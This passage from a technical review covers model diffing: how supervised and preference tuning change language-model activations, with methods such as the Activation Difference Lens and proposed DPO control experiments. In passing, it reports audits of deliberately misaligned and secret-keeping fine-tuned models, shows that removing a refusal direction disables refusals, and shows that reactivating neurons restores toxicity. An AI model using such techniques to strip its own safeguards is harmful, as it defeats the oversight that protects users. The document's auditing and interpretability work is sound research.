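A second task shows how a change can move to later tokens in the prompt in later layers. The models judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. The OLMo 2 base model did this poorly and the SFT model did it well. The table gives the share of that improvement the base model gained when given the SFT model's states.

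| Exchange after layer | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

From layer 20 onwards, the statement's states had no effect. Apparently, SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represents the negated statement, and later positions had then used that representation. The pattern was similar when the statement came before the question, so the model did not need to have processed the question first. In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, while the states after it transferred 96% at layer 10.

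Exchanging activations at a late position transfers all the information that position has received from earlier ones, so it shows where the difference is at that layer, but not which computation produced it. In OLMo 2, an experiment at layer 16 alone would have missed most of the statement's contribution. A claim that a change is located at a few tokens should therefore include results for several layers.

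The representations also changed more at the answer position than at the text positions. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs, and is 1 when the representations differ only by a rotation or change of scale. For OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, it was 0.97–0.999 at the text positions and 0.44–0.99 at the answer position, depending on the layer. High values are weak evidence of similarity here because CKA is biased upwards with only 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions. In Gemma 3, the text representations changed too, with median CKA values of about 0.8, compared with 0.2–0.3 at the answer position.

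Other work cited in *Represented but misread* also suggests that the tokens around the text carry much of the change. Minder and colleagues found that much of what chat tuning adds appears at the template tokens, and Loos and Eberle transferred fine-tuned behaviours mainly through the system prompt and template.

None of the position exchanges isolates preference tuning, because they compare base models with SFT checkpoints or, for Gemma 3, with finished chat models. On the textbook summaries, most of the change came from SFT. OLMo 2's score went from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT, then to −0.46 after DPO. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception on the short chat messages, scoring −0.09 after SFT and −0.30 after DPO. Exchanging positions between those two checkpoints would test where a preference stage had its effect.

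### The Activation Difference Lens

Position exchanges require a behaviour to test. If the effect of the fine-tuning is unknown, a researcher can look for clues in δ instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which does this with text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

1. Average δ over web text at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions. This gives five vectors.
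2. Translate each vector into tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector, as if it were a final hidden state. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?". The vector replaces the activation at the question mark, and the model's next-token predictions indicate what the vector represents.
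3. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled copy of each vector at every token while it answers 20 ordinary requests.
4. Give the tokens and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which has to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent can also send prompts to both models.

Patchscope's results depend on its settings. Words from the prompt can appear among the predictions, so the researchers used three sets of prompt words and kept only the tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 for all three. They also tried 30 scaling factors, and a language model chose the one that produced the largest coherent group of tokens. Selecting for coherence could produce apparent patterns from noise, so the researchers applied the same procedure to each model's average activations. Those averages gave far fewer relevant tokens than δ.

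Steering also used a search to find the largest scale at which at least eight of ten answers remained coherent. Both methods rescale δ to the length of a typical activation and then multiply it by the selected factor. Because of this rescaling, a clear reading shows that the direction of δ is meaningful but doesn't show that the shift was large.

The researchers tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned versions of seven chat models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six were Taboo models, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. A second language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

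| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires only the broad objective. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent had to identify cakes as the topic, while higher grades required specific claims, such as the wrong oven temperature. The lens therefore revealed topics much more reliably than details. Since 20 of the 33 models had learned false facts from documents, the overall percentages mostly reflect results for models trained that way. The advantage was smaller for the Taboo models, which tended to reveal the game when asked.

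The shift extended beyond the first five positions. The researchers followed it up to position 128 in a subset of the models and found that later positions generally carried less information, but still carried some. The best position varied from model to model.

The trace of narrow training also remained readable when the activation difference included a much larger change. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original base model instead of those of the chat model, so δ included all of post-training as well as the false facts. The clues were weaker, but the agent did about equally well. The narrow training had left a clearer trace than the much broader chat training before it.

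### Testing whether the shift is overfitting

Narrow training could produce a constant shift because the training documents share a topic. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by making cake-related words more likely everywhere, without first detecting whether the text is about baking. This makes its predictions worse on other text.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference δ̄ with the base model's. Let P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖² be the projection onto that direction. The new activation is

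P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned = h_tuned − Pδ.

The intervention removes only the part of the change that lies along δ̄. The researchers made this replacement at every token, then measured how next-token loss changed. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data and lower it on ordinary pretraining text.

Loss on the fine-tuning documents, averaged over three false facts per model, rose in all three models. Loss on pretraining text fell in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, which supports the overfitting explanation. It rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B, but replacing control directions was also disruptive in that model. The controls had almost no effect in the other two.

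The intervention removes the whole component of δ along δ̄, which can vary from token to token, so the experiment does not isolate the constant part of the shift. Subtracting the fixed vector δ̄ at every token would test more directly whether the constant shift caused the change in loss.

The researchers also tested this explanation during training by adding as many as 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. Even one piece of web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting.

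Weaker traces sometimes came with weaker learning. In Llama 3.2 1B, the small addition of web text removed the readable trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The trade-off was milder in the other two models. In the models that gave harmful advice, however, mixing in ordinary chat data weakened the traces while the misaligned behaviour largely persisted, so the behaviour did not depend on the full strength of the readable shift. Some of the trace remained, and the agent with the lens still did better than one without it.

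Removing the five average-difference directions from the activations throughout training was also meant to prevent the shift, but it reduced the trace only modestly and made the objective harder to identify in one of three models. The models apparently learned other ways to encode what the documents had in common.

### Broad chat tuning leaves little to read

Chat tuning covers many topics, so a constant push towards one of them would not help much. The appendix of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests whether the lens finds anything in chat-tuned models by comparing the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The developers' training data was not available, so the researchers substituted an open SFT dataset from the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 projects. They gave the grader a general description of chat tuning rather than a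 specific objective.

In most cases, δ gave no more relevant tokens than the ordinary average activations did, and steering with it did not make the outputs clearly more like the chat data. The one exception was the second token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, including phrases such as "under the circumstance", "on this basis" and "in the environment". These might be common in Qwen's chat data, but the researchers could not check. No other position in that model had any relevant tokens.

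A grader can easily mistake irrelevant tokens for relevant ones when the fine-tuning objective is vague. For Llama 3.2 1B, a grader marked "#", "import" and "def" as relevant to chat tuning. These tokens came from the chat model's average activation, not from δ, and the researchers judged them to be false positives.

The researchers also tested an intermediate case, with three versions of an image-reading Qwen2.5 model trained on biomedical, food or satellite pictures. The relevant tokens almost disappeared, and steering had only a small effect. Even so, an agent with the lens and no access to the models did better than an agent that had no lens but could send 50 prompts. Allowing the first agent five prompts removed most of its advantage. That agent could not send images, and it tended to get sidetracked by describing pictures in words and asking the models about them.

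The constant, readable shift in a narrowly tuned model seems to come from what all the training examples have in common, so it is not evidence that RLHF produces such a shift. If a model trained with DPO on a single topic or style also had a constant shift, we couldn't tell from the shift alone whether the preference loss or the narrow data had caused it.

The negative result for chat tuning does not rule out a constant shift, because it shows only that the lens revealed no clear objective in the first few tokens of web text. Nakamura found a large constant component in base–instruct differences, but at the last token of harmful requests in a chat template. Such a shift could encode the start of a reply rather than a topic that a grader could recognise. The three comparisons also cover all of post-training, so they cannot isolate the effect of the preference stage.

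### Putting differences into words

The lens translates δ into isolated tokens or samples of steered text. Two other methods train a language model to describe activations directly. An activation oracle learns from labelled examples to answer questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder, the two-network reader mentioned earlier, needs no labels, because reinforcement learning rewards it for writing descriptions that it can use to rebuild the activation.

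The autoencoder is trained on single activations, so it may not be able to describe a difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this with word analogies inside one model. For example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give a vector that the autoencoder describes with the word "queen". Across four models, 80–87% of the descriptions included the expected word when the activations came from the word's own position. The descriptions almost never included the subtracted word.

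The researchers then gave the autoencoder the activation differences between the Taboo models and their originals on prompts unrelated to the game. It named the secret word most often at the template tokens around the system prompt in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, and at the template tokens at the start of the user's turn in Gemma 3 27B. Words about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", appeared most often at positions inside the system prompt. The assistant's turn was the least informative part.

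The best positions for reading what a model learned come before the user's request, so each Taboo model gives only one distinct δ at each of them, and success there tends to be all or nothing. In the authorship experiments, the difference that affected the answer was near the end of the prompt. A good position for reading can therefore differ from the one that determines the answer.

Two further results are reasons for caution about the autoencoder's descriptions. It often mentioned "book" whatever the secret word was, so mentioning it for the model whose secret word was "book" is weak evidence that it had detected the word. In Llama 3.3 70B, where in-domain prompts caused the largest shift, the autoencoder was less accurate on those prompts, and the share of variance it could reconstruct fell by 0.31.

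The researchers compared the methods by auditing three versions of Qwen2.5 7B that had been fine-tuned on harmful advice and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. An agent used each method's output to describe the fine-tuning, with five runs per model. It could not query the models in these tests. A baseline agent had no information about activations but could send five prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models. Grades run from 1 to 5.

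| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods did better than the baseline on average. Their ranking is uncertain because the oracle was best on financial advice but close to the baseline on medical advice. The lens has the practical advantage of needing no training. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with a label for the style of text, such as a blog article with financial advice. The agent took these recurring labels as the main finding and often missed the misaligned behaviour.

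Further training on differences can help the autoencoder. The researchers rewarded it for naming the secret word in six Taboo models and for completing analogies, then tested it on seven Taboo models it had not seen. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

All these tests used narrow fine-tuning with a known answer. They show that the methods can recover a topic or secret word from δ, but they don't show that the methods could describe the many small changes that a broad preference dataset might cause.

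### Comparing only the outputs

A method that reads δ should also do better than a careful comparison of what the two models write. The baseline agent in the audit made only a weak comparison, since it could send just five prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough one in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected both models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis. Another language model judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

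The method identified unethical, dangerous or harmful advice as a difference in a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. This hypothesis correctly identified the model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, which may explain why an agent with five prompts would miss it. The comparison also showed that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

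The same method failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was female. It found that replies were shorter and less detailed, with more factual errors, but it did not find the assumption. Few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and the replies to those rarely did. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a method with access to the model's internals might have found it. This is the strongest case for reading δ, since a change can exist inside a model without appearing in a given set of replies.

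They also compared this method with running both models' replies through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and finding latents that are active more often on one model's replies. The two methods did about equally well, although the language model gave more general descriptions. A third method, finding the tokens where the models' predictions differed most, mainly found formatting.

Output comparison could also describe a change that was not confined to one topic. Between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it showed that the newer one used more structured formatting, and a manual check showed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Comparing outputs is a sensible first step for studying a broad preference stage, because it shows which behaviours changed and therefore which prompts to use when mapping δ. The results of this output comparison are not directly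 comparable with those of the audit above, because the grading scales differed.

### Average differences as fingerprints

An average difference can be useful even if nobody can describe what it represents. Xu and colleagues use it as a fingerprint to find similar models in large public collections, where descriptions of the training data may be missing or unreliable. For example, a user could compute the vector for a model trained on legal texts and search for other models with nearby vectors.

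The fingerprint vectors cluster by domain, and the clusters remained stable under different fine-tuning settings. The vectors are also roughly additive, in that the vector for a model fine-tuned on two kinds of data together is close to the sum of the vectors for models trained on each kind separately. Xu and colleagues propose using the vectors to choose which models to reuse or merge. The method needs access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot apply it to proprietary models.

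Approximate addition is a useful property to test for preference tuning, but the test requires models that separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. A researcher could train several models on the same responses, some by SFT on the preferred response and some by DPO on the pairs, and repeat this for several datasets. If the fingerprints cluster by dataset, they mainly reflect the content of the training data. If the DPO models also share a component that the SFT models lack, and it appears across datasets and seeds, that would be evidence of a systematic effect of the preference loss.

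## Isolating the effect of preference tuning

The change due to preference tuning alone is

δ_pref = h_after preference tuning − h_after supervised tuning,

at the same layer and token of the same text. It can be a very small part of the difference between the chat and base models. Suppose the supervised difference has length 10 at a typical token, and δ_pref has length 1 and is at right angles to it. Then δ_pref makes up 1/101 of the total squared length, or about 1%. The spectrum of the total would look almost the same whether preference tuning had moved the activations along one direction or a thousand.

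Mukherjee et al. and Altaf measured weight changes that suggest the preference step is often smaller than the supervised one. But these measurements don't determine the length of δ_pref, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in activations.

### What released checkpoints can separate

Researchers can compute δ_pref from the released Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 checkpoints, but published comparisons of these checkpoints appear to cover behaviour more than the size, direction or location of δ_pref.

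*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct on addition problems after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each checkpoint wrote out its reasoning, and the other checkpoints then answered from that text. Given the same reasoning, all three were about equally accurate. Reasoning from the RLVR checkpoint led to more correct answers than reasoning from the SFT or DPO checkpoints, so the improvement came during RLVR, after DPO.

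DPO did change how the model used its own text. The study blocked attention to one statement at a time in all layers and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for later steps and the answer. Statements about carrying digits had more influence in the DPO and final checkpoints than in the SFT one. But linear probes could read the carries about equally well from the SFT and final checkpoints. A training stage can therefore change how a model uses information without making it easier or harder to read from the activations.

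Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage isolates the effect of that stage, but not the effect of the preferences themselves. In OLMo 3, the DPO stage introduced new prompts and responses as well as a new loss. Further supervised training on the preferred responses might have produced a similar δ, and comparing any two of the released checkpoints cannot rule this out.

### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

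Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of a compact change from preference tuning in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They applied DPO directly to the pretrained GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. Because there was no supervised stage, the whole difference between their two models comes from DPO training.

They first looked for toxicity in the original model by training a linear probe on its last layer to recognise toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then searched the feed-forward blocks for neurons that write in the probe's direction. Neuron i adds

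σ(⟨x, kᵢ⟩) vᵢ

to the residual stream, where x is the block's input and σ is the activation function. The key vector kᵢ determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector vᵢ determines what it writes. Several of the neurons they found raised the scores of insults and swear words.

Lee and colleagues subtracted a single toxic vector from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They scaled each vector so that perplexity on ordinary text rose about as much as it did with DPO.

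| Change to GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract the value vector of one neuron | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the main direction of 128 toxic value vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting the probe's direction, a fixed vector, achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This does not show that DPO itself works by adding a fixed vector.

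DPO itself barely changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the toxic neurons kept their keys and values. But these neurons were less active, because small changes across the layers had shifted the residual stream away from the regions that activate them. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset. They also brought back the toxic behaviour by reactivating the neurons, so DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

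An offset δ of this kind can be the same on every prompt and still change the output mainly on prompts that would have triggered a given neuron, because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is close to zero for very negative inputs. Suppose δ lowers ⟨x, kᵢ⟩ by 2. On a prompt where this product was 1, the neuron's activation falls from 0.84 to −0.16. On a prompt where it was −3, the activation was already near zero and stays there.

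The preference data may explain why the change was so compact. The preferred responses were GPT-2's ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Lee and colleagues generated the rejected ones with a method that pushes the model's activations towards a classifier's target, and they used their own toxicity probe as the classifier. The two responses in each pair therefore differed mainly along a direction that GPT-2 already represented. Responses in ordinary preference data differ in many qualities at once, so the result may not hold there. Supervised training on the non-toxic continuations alone would test whether the offset depends on the contrast between responses.

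### Does DPO add one vector?

Raina and colleagues, who argue that DPO amounts to steering, also started from a pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, but used two general preference datasets. Their model therefore had to learn during DPO some of what it would normally learn during SFT, such as answering as an assistant. That could add a large constant shift at the end of every prompt, so their δ may differ from the δ_pref of a model that has already had SFT.

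They stacked the final-layer differences from all prompts into a matrix, without subtracting the mean, and found that the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. They describe this as effectively rank one. However, most prompts' δ had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average, and at 0.94 about 12% of the squared length lies outside the average direction. Each further component accounts for less than 1% as much squared length as the first, so that 12% must be spread over more than a dozen directions.

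The paper's causal evidence comes from moving hidden states along a vector v*. Subtracting v* from the DPO model's final-layer state almost restored the base model's behaviour. If v* is the average δ, we should expect this, because the subtraction removes most of δ and only the output head follows. But the paper also uses v* for the average difference between the embeddings of preferred and rejected tokens, and the result would be more surprising if that were the vector subtracted. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would help to show whether subtracting v* specifically reverses the effect of DPO or damages the model more generally.

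They also plot the DPO gradient at many points around a hidden state and find that the arrows are nearly parallel, but the gradient formula guarantees this for any fixed pair of tokens.

A proposition in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) states that one step of gradient descent on a preference loss L is equivalent to steering, with the learning rate η as the steering strength. The proof averages the gradient over the dataset and updates the activations r directly (r → r − η ∂L/∂r), whereas real training changes them only by updating the weights.

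Raina and colleagues also cite work by Jain and colleagues (2024), which they describe as showing that safety training with DPO adds a small "refusal filter". Such a filter leaves harmless requests almost unchanged and strongly deflects unsafe ones. This is not the same as adding a constant vector. Both could have the form

δ_pref(x) = α(x)c,

where c is one fixed direction. For a constant shift, α is the same on every prompt, while for a filter it is near zero on harmless prompts and large on unsafe ones. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't tell the two apart. Plotting α(x) separately for harmless and unsafe requests would.

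### The refusal direction

We can also test for a filter with the refusal direction (the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones). Let r_S be this vector in the supervised checkpoint and r_P the same vector after preference tuning. Subtracting one from the other gives

r_P − r_S = (mean δ_pref on harmful requests) − (mean δ_pref on harmless requests).

If preference tuning had added the same vector to every prompt's activations, that vector would cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other, and the refusal direction would stay exactly the same. A large change in the refusal direction during DPO would therefore be evidence against a purely constant shift. A constant shift could still make the model refuse more often, but it would also move harmless requests towards refusal.

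*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) describes two interventions that Arditi and colleagues (2024) used to target refusal. One adds a direction to the activations at a single layer, and the other removes each activation's component along that direction at every layer and token. These interventions show whether the direction controls refusal within one model, but not which training stage created it.

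Results from Weng et al. and Galichin et al. suggest that base models already represent harmfulness and that post-training strengthens the connection between this representation and refusal. Neither study separated the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning.

A researcher with staged checkpoints could test when the connection forms by computing the refusal direction in the base, SFT and DPO models and removing each version from the DPO model. If removing the SFT version stops refusals as well as removing the DPO version does, preference tuning has mostly reused an existing direction. If removing the SFT version has little effect, DPO probably changed the direction. Random directions of the same length should serve as controls in both tests.

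### Fixed vectors against input-dependent changes

Researchers also compute steering vectors from preference data, usually as the average activation on preferred responses minus the average on rejected ones. Such a vector is a difference between two sets of texts within one model, whereas δ_pref is a difference between two models on the same text. If steering with the vector works, the model already represents something about the preference, but preference tuning may still change other directions.

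La Cava and Tagarelli compute vectors of this kind from about 100 preference pairs. They report better results than DPO and SimPO on school mathematics and programming tests, with far less computation. They argue that a single vector can generalise, citing the low cosine similarity between the activations for some preferred and rejected responses. This shows that the activations for the two responses in a pair are far apart, but not that different pairs differ in the same direction. Checking that requires the cosine similarity between the difference vectors of separate pairs.

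Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anatomy of Alignment* that a fixed vector did much worse on broader preference data. They started from Gemma 2 2B Instruct and used UltraFeedback, a large and varied preference dataset. They measured the SimPO loss on held-out pairs, which falls as the model gives preferred responses a higher average log-probability per token relative to rejected ones.

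They compared fixed vectors with an adapter that steers differently at each token. A pretrained SAE with about 65,000 latents represents the activation x at layer 12. The adapter computes a change for every latent,

v = S(W x + b),

where S sets small values to zero and shrinks the others towards zero. The SAE's decoder turns v into a vector that the adapter adds to the residual stream, with a further rule that keeps latent strengths from becoming negative. The adapter can strengthen some latents and weaken others, and it changed 95 per token on average. Training it left the language model's own weights unchanged.

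| Intervention on Gemma 2 2B Instruct | SimPO loss | Share of full training's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.99 | 0% |
| Best vector computed in the residual stream | 5.64 | 28% |
| Best vector computed in the SAE's latents | 5.39 | 33% |
| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 | 92% |
| Full SimPO training | 2.19 | 100% |

With the researchers' settings, the loss on a pair is −log σ(10g − 5), where σ is the logistic function and g is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If every pair had the same g, a loss of 6.99 would mean g = −0.20, so the original model would assign a higher average log-probability to the rejected responses. The best fixed vector would bring g to −0.04, the adapter to 0.25 and full training to 0.29. In practice g varies between pairs, so these values only give a sense of scale.

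Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector lacks the capacity for preference learning on varied data. This is plausible, but their comparison changes several things at once. The fixed vectors are averages over 1,000 pairs, and only the adapter was trained to lower the loss. The adapter's weight matrix has about 150 million entries, while a fixed vector in this model has 2,304. The method in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) learns a fixed vector by preference optimisation, so it would be a fairer comparison. Ferrao and colleagues expect the same limit to apply to that method but do not test it.

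A more informative series of tests would start with a trained fixed vector, then let its strength vary with the input, then allow 2, 10 and 100 directions. A large gain at the second step would mean the change needs one direction with variable strength. If the loss kept falling up to 100 directions, one direction would not be enough.

To see what the adapter had learned, the researchers used a language model to sort the SAE's latents by their descriptions. "Alignment" latents concerned topics such as honesty, ethics and refusal, while "style" latents concerned features such as punctuation, lists and code formatting. They then switched off the adapter's changes to each group.

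| Adapter's changes switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment latents | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style latents | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style changes removed 58% of the adapter's improvement, while switching off the alignment changes removed about 1%. The latents that the adapter strengthened most included ones for punctuation in code, code comments and dashes. The 9B model depended less on style. When the researchers trained a new 9B adapter that could not use style latents, its loss was 2.62, almost as low as the first adapter's, so style latents were not necessary for a low loss.

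The adapter also produced very poor text, sometimes leaving out the spaces between words. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with reference answers, the win rate fell from 8.5% to 1.0% for the 2B model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the 9B model. A low preference loss therefore doesn't guarantee good responses, and an adapter that damages text this badly may not work in the same way as ordinary preference tuning. The study also did not measure δ for the fully trained SimPO model. Its results are good evidence that simple average vectors fall well short on this loss, but only indirect evidence about what preference tuning does to activations.

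Steering can vary with the input without damaging text. *DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, presents an SAE-based method that chooses latents according to the prompt and changes only those active at the current token. The paper reports better scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and competitive results on AlpacaEval for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models.

### Restricting DPO to a block of layers

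In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) tested how well DPO works when it can change only part of the network. They added LoRA adapters to the attention blocks of nine consecutive layers in Qwen2.5 7B, or eleven in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained on 10,000 preference pairs. They did this for eight overlapping windows of layers in each model, with three seeds per window.

The middle windows of layers gave the lowest held-out loss. In Qwen, the average loss was 0.6919 for layers 0–8 and 0.6753 for layers 13–21. In Llama, the lowest loss was 0.6559, for layers 6–16, and the two deepest windows were above 0.681. Training had a small effect in all cases. The model and its reference are identical before training, so the DPO loss starts at ln 2, or 0.6931. The best Qwen window lowered it by 0.018, and the first window lowered it by about 0.001.

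The researchers also spread the middle block's adapter parameters over every layer, keeping the total the same. The loss was lower when the adapters were only in the middle block, by 0.0086 in Qwen and 0.0057 in Llama. But two language-model judges preferred Llama's responses when the adapters were in every layer. The layers where DPO lowers the loss most easily may therefore not be the ones that improve the answers most.

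Even if training one block alone worked much better than training any other, that would not show where unrestricted DPO makes its changes. Suppose two layers contribute to a preference score as 2a + b, where a and b are trainable and start at zero, and training has to raise the score to 10. Training either layer alone is enough, with a = 5 or b = 10. If both are trainable, the gradient always changes a twice as fast as b, so training ends at a = 4 and b = 2, with the first layer contributing 8 and the second 2. Training each layer separately would show that either is sufficient, but not how much each contributes when they are trained together.

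The results from Llama show similar redundancy. The losses for layers 3–13, 6–16 and 9–19 were too close to separate reliably, so none of these windows is uniquely necessary. To find out where ordinary DPO acts, a researcher should train all the layers together and then reset one block at a time to its earlier weights. In a related test, Chen and colleagues removed the trained adapters in Llama's selected middle window. This made its responses worse, which is evidence that the trained model was using them.

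### An experiment that could isolate preference tuning

A decisive experiment would start from one supervised checkpoint and train three kinds of model from it.

- **DPO** on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.
- **Further SFT** on the preferred responses alone.
- **Shuffled DPO** on the same pairs, with preferred and rejected swapped in a random half.

Comparing DPO with further SFT shows the effect of the contrast with rejected responses. Shuffled DPO trains on the same text with the same loss as DPO, so comparing those two shows the effect of the labels. A change that appears equally in all three models is an effect of further training, not of preferences.

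The update sizes should match, since a larger update can look more structured just because it stands out more from noise. Zhou's controlled comparison of instructions and made-up codes matched them closely, with update norms between 9.19 and 9.71 in all the Qwen runs. The researcher can save checkpoints often and compare those where the total weight change has the same norm. Comparing the models after equal numbers of steps is also useful, because matching the norm may mean stopping one kind of training early.

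Each kind of training needs at least five seeds, and some runs should use separate halves of the preference data. The test prompts should include requests both like and unlike those in the training data. The researcher should also check that the DPO models prefer the better response on held-out pairs more often than the controls do, since otherwise there is no preference effect to locate.

The next step is to test whether a candidate part of δ_pref is sufficient and whether it is necessary. Let h_S be the supervised model's activation, h_P the DPO model's, and P a projection onto a few directions. Inserting

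h_S + Pδ_pref

into the DPO model, in place of its own activation, tests sufficiency. Inserting

h_P − Pδ_pref

tests necessity. The first measures how much of the behaviour returns when only the candidate part is present, and the second measures how much disappears without it. The researcher should choose P using one set of prompts and test it on another.

The controls are random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a random ten-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.24% of δ_pref's squared length, so almost any candidate will do better. A harder control draws random ten-dimensional subspaces from within the top 100 principal components of δ_pref. The researcher should also choose a threshold before looking at the results, such as the table's example of 75% of the behavioural gap.

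| Meaning of "localised" | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Few directions | About ten directions restore 75% of the gap, and removing them eliminates 75%. Random subspaces do much worse. | The effect grows slowly as the subspace expands, and reaching 75% takes hundreds of directions. |
| Few features | A small fixed set of diff-SAE latents passes both tests. Random latents with similar activity and direction lengths do not. | Every small set fails, or different prompts need different latents and the total runs into the thousands. |
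| Few layers | Resetting one small block to its supervised weights eliminates 75% of the gap, and copying that block into the supervised model restores 75%. | Each block contributes roughly in proportion to its size, or the chosen block works only with changes elsewhere. |
| Few tokens or inputs | Exchanging activations at a few positions passes both tests at several layers, or the gap occurs mainly on one kind of request. | Random sets of positions work as well, or the effect is similar across positions and kinds of request. |

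The control for layers is a random set of the same number of layers. The control for tokens is a random set of positions, with prompt and reply positions drawn separately.

Any of these results would show that the change is localised, but attributing it to preferences also requires showing that the controls lack it. If shuffled DPO has the same ten directions with the same effects, DPO makes a low-dimensional change that the preferences didn't cause. This is a realistic possibility, because in Altaf's experiment the labels barely affected the main directions of the weight update.

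### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher runs the experiment at layer 16 of a 32-layer model. Putting the supervised activations into the DPO model at that layer creates a KL gap of 0.200. Adding back ten directions of δ_pref reduces the gap to 0.030, so they recover 85%. Random ten-dimensional subspaces from the top 100 components recover 10%. Removing the ten directions from the DPO model creates a gap of 0.150, or 75% of the original gap. The change therefore passes both tests for lying in a few directions.

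Eight of the ten directions also appear in the shuffled DPO models. The other two span a plane, Q, that the shuffled models lack. Q alone recovers only 15% of the KL gap. The researcher then measures how often each model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the preferred response in a held-out pair.

| Model or intervention (invented) | Preferred response favoured |
|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 55% |
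| Further SFT | 59% |
| Shuffled DPO | 55% |
| DPO | 70% |
| DPO with supervised activations at layer 16 | 57% |
| The same, with the Q part of δ_pref added back | 67% |
| The same, with a random plane added back instead | 57% |
| DPO with the Q part removed | 59% |
| DPO with the eight shared directions removed | 69% |

The gap at layer 16 is 70 − 57 = 13 percentage points. Adding Q restores 10 points (77%), and removing it eliminates 11 (85%). The two directions therefore account for most of the preference effect. Most of the general change in the model's predictions comes from the eight shared directions. If the researcher had measured only the KL gap, they would have attributed the wrong directions to preference tuning.

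The result for layers is different. The middle layers matter slightly more than others, but the change is not confined to them. Resetting the middle third of the network to its supervised weights lowers the DPO model's score from 70% to 62%, which removes eight of the 15 points that DPO added. Resetting random sets of the same number of layers lowers it to 64% on average. Copying the DPO model's middle third into the supervised model raises the supervised model's score only from 55% to 60%.

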